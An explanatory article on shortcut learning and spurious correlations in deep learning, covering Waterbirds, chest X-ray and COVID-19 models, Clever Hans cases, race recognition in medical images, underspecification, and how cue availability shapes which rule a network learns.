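# What Developers Can Know About What a Deep Learning Model Responds To

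## What it means to know what a model responds to

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning behind most image recognition and the language models in chatbots. Its programs are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. A developer who wants software to tell one kind of bird from another collects photographs labelled with the right answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network to fit them. The resulting network may be very accurate, but nobody decides which properties of a photograph should determine its answer, so the developers have to investigate that afterwards. How far they can succeed depends a good deal on what counts as finding out.

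### Training, weights and activations

A network receives its input as numbers, which are the brightness values of pixels for a photograph and stand for words or pieces of words for text. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of coefficients, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the totals, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A layer thus turns the numbers h into φ(Wh + b), where W holds the weights, b holds further learned constants and φ is the simple function. The numbers a layer computes for a particular input are called its activations, and they become the input to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. In a language model, the possible answers are the words or word pieces that could come next.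 The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every input.

Training sets the weights. They start out random, or as a copy from a network that someone trained earlier for another purpose. The procedure runs examples through the network, measures with a quantity called the loss how far the scores are from the right answers, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this many thousands of times. The standard goal, as Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, state it, is to find the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples:

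(1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label (the right answer), and ℓ is the loss on that one example. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network learning to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives images and labels, but no information about what defines either type. The formula has no term for bills, feathers or water, so any weights that get the labels right meet the training objective.

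This is why developers have no written rule to consult. In one sense the weights are the rule, and developers can read every one of them. But ResNet-50, an image network widely used in research, has about 25 million weights, and none is labelled with a feature such as "shoreline". Developers can't rely on a specification either, because the intended solution to a complex problem is mostly impossible to formalise, according to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020).

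### Cues, intended features and shortcuts

A cue is any property of the input that can change a model's output. In a photograph of a bird, the shape of the bill and the lake in the background may both be cues. An intended feature is a property that the developers meant the model to use, such as the bird's anatomy. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and fails where the correlation is absent.

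Spurious correlations have two origins, according to Steinmann and colleagues. Some exist in the world. For example, waterbirds are found on water more often than landbirds are. Others come from how people collect data. If every waterbird picture in a dataset happens to carry a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, the signature predicts the label only in that dataset.

Calling a feature "spurious" is also a judgement about the purpose of the task. If the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the lake would be the intended feature and the bird would be the distraction. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) leaves each analyst to decide what counts as spurious in each application. Investigating a network can therefore show that its output depends on the background, but deciding whether it should requires knowing what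 the task is.

### The Waterbirds example

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset, Waterbirds, in which all of this can be measured. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the 4,795 training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

| Group | Training images | Background-only rule | Trained network's test error |
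|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right | 0.4% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong | 21% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong | 40% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right | 5% |

A rule that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it shows water is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the training images, or 95.0%. Sagawa and colleagues put half of each bird type on each background in the test set, so the rule scores 50% there. A developer whose test images had the same mix as the training images would see only the 95% accuracy.

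Two measures distinguish these cases. Average accuracy is the share of all images that the model gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy within any group when the images are grouped by label and cue, as in the table. The background-only rule has an average accuracy of 95% on the training mix and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way fell between that rule and the intended one. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The error rates in the table come from the slides in which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) presented the same paper. The average hides the problem because waterbirds on land are 56 of the 4,795 training images, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers it by only about half a percentage point. Both the bird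 and the background affected the network's answers, whereas a network following the background-only rule would have got every waterbird on land wrong.

The same measures work for text. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the task is to say whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports that 11,158 of the 14,671 training pairs with a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence are contradictions. Sagawa and colleagues trained a language model on MultiNLI, and its accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in its worst group.

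Worst-group accuracy has an obvious limitation. Somebody has to name the cue before there are any groups to compare.

### Whether, which and how

People who ask what a model responds to may be asking any of three things:

- Does the model respond to a particular cue that someone has named?
- Which cues does it respond to, out of everything in the input?
- How does the network compute the response?

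A model f responds to a named cue c on input x if f(x) differs from f(x′), where x′ is x with only c changed. Veitch and colleagues formalise the opposite condition, counterfactual invariance, in which the prediction stays the same whatever value the cue takes. One of their examples is a program that rates the sentiment of reviews. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the rating.

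The definition concerns one input at a time, so a general claim ("this model uses the background") needs many inputs and a rate. It also needs to specify whether f(x) is the final answer or the score behind it, because a new background can lower the waterbird score without changing the answer. The tester must also choose what to change the cue into. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey, their network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. *ExMap* (2024) reports a network whose average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 44.2% on test images of supposedly the same kind. These results are hard to reconcile, but a bird on a blank background resembles nothing in the training data, and a network's output on such an image may depend on details of its training that have little to do with lakes and forests.

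Even when a well-made edit shows that a model responds to one cue, the model may also respond to others that nobody has tested. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, made a version of Waterbirds with a second planted cue, a faint watermark that agreed with the label in 90% of training images, while the background agreed in 95%. The trained network used both. An investigator who swapped backgrounds would have confirmed a real dependence but learned nothing about the watermark. Acting on that partial knowledge also reduced accuracy on some images. When Alavi retrained the network on images with randomised backgrounds, its accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background had been helping to counteract the watermark.

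A negative result from a counterfactual test can also mislead. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows a case from the philosophy of causation in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if one is taken away, and neither rock counts as a cause under the simple counterfactual test. Alavi produced the equivalent with pictures of cats and dogs that carried eight planted cues, each of which usually agreed with the label. Changing one cue rarely altered the network's answer, because the remaining cues were enough to support it. A test that counted changed answers found none of the cues in three of five training runs, while a test that tracked the score found all eight. This fits Mueller's expectation that several causes inside a network will often add up, each with a measurable effect,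 and it is a good reason to measure scores as well as answers. Measuring scores does not help with a cue that nobody thought to test.

Even a complete list of what a network responds to doesn't show how it computes its response, because two networks can give the same answers by different internal routes. Kirichenko and colleagues partly answered this question for Waterbirds. They fed their network each bird without its background and each background without its bird, and found that the sum of the two scores was close to the score for the whole picture. This suggests that the network processes bird and background almost separately and sums the evidence at the end. The experiment doesn't show which features of the picture count as evidence of water, such as colour, texture or a horizon line, or which layers detect them.

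### Encoded and used

A network encodes a piece of information if someone can read it from the activations, and uses that information if changing it changes the output. A network can encode information without using it, so finding information in the activations is not enough to settle which cues matter.

Suppose a network's last activations are just two numbers, h₁ and h₂. h₁ is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and h₂ is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The waterbird score is 3h₁ + 0h₂. Anyone who inspects h₂ can tell the type of bird without error, but the network's answer never depends on h₂.

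Kirichenko and colleagues got close to this in practice. They made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a 7 or 9 in the bottom half. The bottom digit determined the label, but in training the top digit also predicted it perfectly. On test images where the two digits indicated different labels, the network's accuracy was 0% because it relied entirely on the top digit. Yet a simple classifier trained on the network's late activations recovered the bottom digit about 99% of the time. Perhaps more tellingly, the same procedure recovered the bottom digit with 92.5% accuracy from a control network trained on the top digits alone. Nothing in that network's training required it to distinguish a 7 from a 9, so much of what one can read from activations may be a by-product of general-purpose image processing.

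The distinction matters when repairing a model. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on Waterbirds and retrained only its last layer, using a small dataset in which all four groups were the same size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The activations already held usable information about the bird, but the old last layer had given too much weight to the background. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that, on several image and text problems, ordinary training leaves the intended features about as readable as specialised training does. Such a repair does not prove that the shortcut has gone. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reproduced the gain but questions whether the predictions had stopped depending on all the unwanted features.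 Higher accuracy on waterbirds on land means that the background causes fewer errors there, but it may still affect the scores.

### What would count as a good explanation

An explanation should be faithful, meaning that it gives the actual cause of the output. For example, someone might say that a network labelled a gull a waterbird because the bird has webbed feet and a long bill. That explanation is false if replacing the sea with a forest changes the label and altering the feet and bill does not, even if an ornithologist would classify the bird by those features.

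An explanation of what a model responds to should also predict what the model will do on inputs that nobody has tried yet. Loose explanations fail this test quickly. If a network went only by the background, it would get every waterbird on land wrong, but the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained got 60% of them right. That result is consistent with an explanation in which evidence from the bird and from the background adds up, and such an explanation can make numerical predictions if it specifies how much each contributes. Alavi tested this approach on cat and dog pictures with four planted cues. Alavi measured the effect of reversing one cue at a time on each picture, then used those measurements to predict the network's accuracy on groups of pictures with several cues reversed at once. The predictions accounted for almost all of the variation between groups (an R² of 0.996, where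 1 is perfect). Conditions were about as favourable as they could be, since Alavi had planted every cue and could reverse each one exactly.

Nobody has that list for an ordinary trained model, and an explanation can fit the inputs that suggested it but fail on new ones. Mueller advises evaluating explanations on held-out data that differ in controlled ways from the data behind them. For example, an explanation of a model trained on Waterbirds that came from images of lakes and bamboo forests might be tested on images of gulls in a car park and sparrows on a ferry.

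## Case reports of trained models using unintended cues

Sagawa and colleagues knew what to look for in Waterbirds because they had put the cue there themselves. Most unintended cues get into training data by accident, so someone has to notice them. People have usually done so in one of three ways: a model did badly on data from a new place, a heatmap (a picture marking the parts of an input that supposedly contributed most to the output) marked an unexpected part, or someone suspected a particular cue and tested for it.

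### Failures at other hospitals

Developers of networks that read chest X-rays used to test them on held-out images from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. For *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) also tested theirs on images from another source, which they said no study of radiology networks had yet done. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931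 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on the X-rays from Indiana.

The unintended cue was the hospital where the X-ray was taken. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH, so a model that could tell the hospitals apart could do well without using the lungs. Zech and colleagues found that ranking every X-ray only by its hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test images. Within a single hospital, where this ranking doesn't help, the trained network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

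A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. It detected a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but the token was barely necessary, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions in each NIH image were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network was also recognising hospitals. Zech and colleagues got better evidence by resampling the training data so that only the pneumonia rates varied. With a rate of 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 patients there had pneumonia,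 but the pattern is what one would expect if the network uses the hospital as a cue whenever that improves its predictions on the training data.

Training and testing at one site would not have solved the problem. A network could also tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency scans were stored in inverted colours. Zech and colleagues discovered these differences only afterwards, when they inspected the images by hand. Once developers have identified a cue, they can sometimes train a model to ignore it. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia model to ignore whether the X-ray beam entered through the patient's front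 or back, and its results at outside hospitals improved.

By then other developers were making a more extreme version of the same mistake. From March 2020 several groups published networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. They had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model from 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

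DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. Counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it didn't help either. Heatmaps suggested that the network was using left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders, along with some genuine evidence in the lungs. To check, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches had as large an effect.

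The shortcut went unreported for about half a year. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review, done a year into the pandemic, that found a lack of clinically viable models. The paper names shortcut learning as a major reason. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers built to detect particular shortcuts in a dataset. These classifiers showed that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The negative result for those three datasets applies only to sharpness and contrast.

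Testing on outside data can also fail to expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data much as it did in the training data, so a model that relied on positioning would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. A model that relied on the patient's sex, which networks could recognise at new hospitals, would also keep some of its accuracy if more men than women had the disease in both places.

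### Heatmaps that pointed somewhere odd

Around 1900, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to count. Steinmann and colleagues recount that it was reading the faces of the people who asked the questions, and could not answer when it couldn't see them. Researchers now call models that rely on unintended cues "Clever Hans" models, and the best-known example also involves horses.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The heatmaps for one, a deep network, marked the horse and rider. The heatmaps for the other, an older type of classifier called a Fisher vector model, marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. When the researchers cut out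 the tag, the Fisher vector model's confidence dropped sharply, while the deep network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the benchmark's organisers and competing teams had missed the copyright watermark for many years. The photographs came from Flickr, where pictures of horses very often had one. Few people ever look through thousands of training images, and measuring accuracy on the test images did not reveal the problem because they had the same watermarks.

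The horse case is therefore not strictly about deep learning, but the deep network also relied on an unintended cue. It accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the borders of the others, and the padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding as evidence of an aeroplane, and its output changed considerably when the researchers padded the pictures differently. They had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye, and found it only after using a program to group similar heatmaps.

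*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports similar cues in models that learn without category labels. Other developers build on such models, so one bad cue can end up in many products. One of the models was PubMedCLIP, which learned by matching medical images to their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used a heatmap that shows which parts of two images make the model treat them as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, it highlighted the lettering on the images.

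A classifier built on PubMedCLIP to detect COVID-19 in X-rays was right 88.6% of the time, averaged over the two classes. It made no errors on X-rays from NIH. On those from the internet collection, it was right 75.2% of the time and diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 X-rays from patients who didn't have it. That is a rate of 40%, but the sample is too small for the rate to be precise. The evidence is firmer for CLIP, a general image model published in 2021. CLIP relied on a logo to recognise garbage trucks, and the accuracy of a truck classifier built on it fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every picture. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought the accuracy back to 85.0%.

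Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple program that looked for manufacturing defects by measuring how far a picture differed from pictures of good products. The program had come to depend on fine-grained noise in the background. When the researchers shrank the pictures with a better method, which smooths such noise away, the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the picture quality had improved. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that uses a deep network, also got worse, though by less.

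In all of these studies, the heatmap only led the researchers to suspect an unintended cue. They confirmed it by changing the images or the test set, which was wise because heatmaps can be unreliable. A person also has to recognise that the highlighted area should not affect the model's output, which is easy for a tag in the corner but much harder for a cue with no particular location.

### Race in medical images

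Earlier studies had found that models reading chest X-rays wrongly declared patients healthy more often if they were Black or female. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, suspected that networks could recognise race from the image itself. Radiologists widely assumed this was almost impossible, and the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop* reports that radiologists do no better than chance when they try.

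Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White) from medical images. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data. It was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached only 0.66 with X-rays of 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the training method limited that earlier result, but they could not check because they had no access to the data.

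They then tried to find the cue. If networks were really detecting body build, for instance, then body build alone should predict race about as well as the image does. It doesn't, and neither do the other factors they tried:

| Suspected factor | AUC from the factor alone | AUC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Diagnosed diseases | at most 0.61 | 0.97 |
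| Age, sex, disease and body build together | at most 0.65 | above 0.95 |

Bone density is visible in the image, so it needed a different test. The researchers clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows, and the AUC for Black patients was still 0.96. They concede that some bone may have remained. Networks they trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital also still predicted race.

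One result that fits less well is the AUC of 0.75 that Gichoya and colleagues found after equalising the distribution of diseases across the groups in the training data. A smaller training set might explain it, or disease may contribute more than the diagnostic labels indicate. The researchers acknowledge that several such factors together could account for part of the effect.

Networks could still detect the signal in severely degraded images. Their AUCs were above 0.95 on X-rays of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and they did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. With added noise the AUC was 0.74 to 0.80, and with blurring it was 0.64 to 0.72. Networks also performed well when trained on images with so much coarse structure filtered out that the radiologists on the research team could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with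 the whole. Heatmaps helped little because no region stood out consistently, and the AUC was still at least 0.67 when the regions they did mark were covered.

The researchers knew that a cue existed but could not identify it. They had ruled out several factors as the whole explanation and shown that the information was spread across the image and across coarse and fine detail.

Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, later found that the technical settings used to take X-rays affect how networks recognise race. Mitigating these factors also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the difference between patient groups in how often a model labels sick people as healthy. This is compatible with the earlier single-hospital tests, because staff can use one machine differently for different patients. For example, if more patients from one group are X-rayed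 in bed, the angle of the picture carries some information about race. Lotter's finding shows that the settings contribute to the cue, but not that they are the whole cue.

Other studies also point to indirect cues. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) argue that confounders (other factors correlated with race) mediate the prediction of race from chest X-rays. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well at new institutions but race poorly, and attributes what success they had with race to known confounders. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could still predict race accurately after the researchers removed the heart from the images. Heatmaps highlighted fat under the skin and image artefacts. The cue may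 well differ between types of scan.

Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models trained to detect disease appear to use race, but the networks in their own experiments had been trained to predict race. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports a more relevant experiment, in which researchers took networks trained to measure breast density and retrained them to predict race. The retrained networks had an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.95 for a network trained to predict race from the start. This suggests that the density networks encode some information about race, but it doesn't show that they use it to measure density.

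*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models for differences in their errors between patient groups. On data from one hospital, no model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups, though the test could have missed moderate differences. The false alarm rate differed in 107 models. The models apparently rank patients about equally well within each group but give higher scores to one group, so a single cut-off produces unequal errors. When the researchers pooled data from two hospitals and compared only patients of similar age, from the same hospital and with the same X-ray view, the difference remained in 88 models. Age and view therefore don't explain all of it, and the rest might come from a race cue or an unrecorded difference in illness.

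### Scanners and internet traffic

Researchers in newer fields have also found unintended cues by testing for ones they suspected. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the resulting ultrasound, which shows, for example, how much oxygen the blood carries. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) knew that X-ray and MRI networks can recognise scanners, and in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* they asked whether photoacoustic networks can too. The same group had reported a year earlier, in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, that photoacoustic models could use a patient's sex as a shortcut.

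The dataset had images of 295 people, 153 of them with peripheral artery disease, taken with two machines of the same model. Each machine left traces in its images, such as streaks from broken sensors. Even after the researchers corrected the images for the traces they knew about, a network could still identify the machine perfectly. A patch 3 millimetres across was enough to identify it with an AUC of 0.98. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77, so a model trained to do that could learn to use the machine as a shortcut.

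Bender and colleagues then chose training images so that the machine and the disease were correlated to varying degrees. With no correlation, the network did about equally well on both machines. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, and at a correlation of 1 the network relied entirely on which machine had produced the image. The researchers created the correlation themselves, so the result shows a risk for future studies that pool data from several hospitals, but it is not evidence that a model in use has the problem. The two machines were also different versions, so identical ones might be harder to tell apart.

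Classifiers of encrypted internet traffic are trained to identify which app produced it, or whether it comes from malware, using only what remains visible, such as addresses and timing. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 19 public datasets. They first calculated how strongly each visible field was associated with the correct answer, then judged whether there was a good reason for the association. Internet addresses and port numbers were among the most strongly associated fields for every task. These can identify an app in a dataset simply because of how the traffic was recorded, and they stop working when addresses change.

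A strong association in the data doesn't mean that a model uses it, so Wang and colleagues also masked the suspect fields. On a 2016 dataset, randomising addresses and ports cut the accuracy of NetMamba, a pre-trained network, from 88.5% to 78.2%. On one malware dataset, the same change lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Models also differed in how much they relied on the same field. On traffic from phone apps, blanking out the numbers that keep data packets in order lowered NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 85.7%, but a decision tree, a much simpler model, lost only 1.4 percentage points.

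Researchers had warned about some of these fields before, and several developers already removed addresses routinely. Wang and colleagues don't recommend removing addresses everywhere. In a factory network where addresses never change, an address may be a good cue.

### Shortcuts that nobody has found

These cases can't be used to estimate how common shortcuts are. A shortcut is reported only if someone finds it and thinks it worth publishing, and a developer who checks a model and finds nothing wrong rarely writes a paper about it. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology. Most of the medical models described above are not among these devices. Researchers trained them for their own studies, often on the same few public datasets.

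Each way of discovering cues also finds some kinds more easily than others. Testing on outside data exposes cues that stop working elsewhere, and heatmaps work best for cues in an obviously wrong place. Testing a suspicion requires someone to think of the cue first. A cue that works at every hospital, is spread over the whole image and has no familiar name could escape all three. The race signal had the first two properties, but researchers found it because race has a name and hospitals record it, so they could train a network to look for it. An equally strong signal for something hospitals don't record would be much harder to find.

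Figures for how long shortcuts went unnoticed are biased for a similar reason, since they include only shortcuts that people eventually caught. Those in the COVID-19 models went unnoticed for about half a year and the horse tags for many years, but the time is still increasing for any that remain uncaught.

Studies that test every model in a group, including those that nobody suspects, come closer to measuring how often models use unintended cues. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heatmaps from a small group of defect detectors with outlines of the real defects, and found that every detector was sometimes right for the wrong reason. The comparison was possible because people had already marked the defects pixel by pixel. Nobody has done this for most tasks, and it isn't clear that anyone could for a chest X-ray.

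## Why training data and accuracy do not settle which cues a model learned

A model with excellent test results can rely on an unknown shortcut because several different rules may give the same answers on all the data its developers have. Suppose that every waterbird in the training images has a long bill (cue A) and is on water (cue B), while no landbird has either. Only two of the four possible combinations appear in training, and four rules fit them perfectly:

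| Rule for answering "waterbird" | Both cues | Neither cue | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Use B | yes | no | no | yes |
| Use either | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Require both | yes | no | no | no |

All four rules have the same training loss, and the same accuracy on any test set where the cues agree. They differ only on long-billed birds on land and short-billed birds on water, so more images in which the cues agree won't help tell them apart. Each additional cue increases the number of rules that fit the data. If k yes-or-no cues always agree in training, 2^(2^k − 2) rules fit, which is 64 for three cues and more than a billion for five.

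Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with this layout, but did no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned to use position. A rule based on shape would also have fitted the training pictures, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

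### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. The pipeline is the whole procedure that produces a model, including the data, network design and training settings.

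They distinguish underspecification from cases where accuracy conflicts with the developers' intentions. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. The most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink, because the doctors may have known things the photograph doesn't show. Every well-trained model would then share the defect of relying on the ink. In an underspecified problem, a model that follows the intended rule would score just as well as the others, but nothing in the pipeline selects it.

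The problem also arises in models much simpler than neural networks. In a standard epidemic model, infections at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. Yet infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first epidemic and below 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happened to start.

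Neural networks also have an arbitrary starting point, because a number called the random seed determines their initial weights and often the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Even on the ordinary images, two of these networks gave different answers 16% of the time.

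Another of their experiments tested whether models relied on gender stereotypes. They trained five copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, and adapted each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The 100 resulting models again differed only in their seeds, and all their ratings agreed well with people's, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. If a model ignores gender stereotypes, the two similarity scores should be equal. The correlation between the gap in scores and the actual share of women in each profession was about 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. This correlation is an imperfect measure of reliance on gender because it doesn't show how large the gaps are, but the models clearly hadn't all learned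 the same thing.

Changing the seed produces only a small part of the range of models a pipeline could return, so these experiments probably understate the problem. The optimisation procedure also affects which function a model learns. For models of financial data, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) describes this procedure as an implicit prior, meaning a built-in preference among functions that fit equally well. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to call one medical imaging model better than another.

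It is less clear whether larger models have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a bigger image network that was first trained on 300 million images. Its accuracy still varied far more on low-contrast images (a standard deviation of 1.9 points) than on ordinary ones (0.1 points). There is some evidence that scale helps in language models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models with different seeds disagreed about the next word. The larger models became more alike late in training, while the smaller ones never did. Scale may therefore remove some of the arbitrariness, although agreement was less reliable for rare words and for words that carry content. Even when models agree, they may all have learned the same shortcut.

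### Predictivity and availability

Which of several equally accurate rules a model learns isn't completely random. Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. The data must contain a cue that happens to predict the label, such as grass behind most of the cows, and training must produce a decision rule that uses it. For example, standard image networks rely heavily on texture and classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Larger datasets don't necessarily prevent shortcuts, because systematic biases remain in them.

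This leaves open which of several sufficient cues a network will use. In a simple experiment with two cues, *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) found that the network relied on the low-level cue when both were equally present. When the researchers made that cue unreliable, the network also used the more abstract one. The network may have relied on the low-level cue because networks needed fewer passes through the data to learn it.

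Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary them independently, they generated data in which every example has a core cue z_c and a shortcut cue z_s, and the network receives

x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

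Here w_c and w_s are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and the α's set how strongly each cue appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without making it more accurate.

The two cues were correlated, so even a statistically optimal classifier would partly rely on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with that classifier. They ran both on a grid of 900 combinations of the two cues and calculated how much more closely each one's answers followed the shortcut than the core cue. The network's score minus the optimal classifier's score was the network's "shortcut bias".

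When each cue was right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was sufficiently more available, they relied more on it even if it was less accurate. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the more available cue. Networks without the nonlinear step between layers had almost no bias, but a single layer with that step was enough to produce it.

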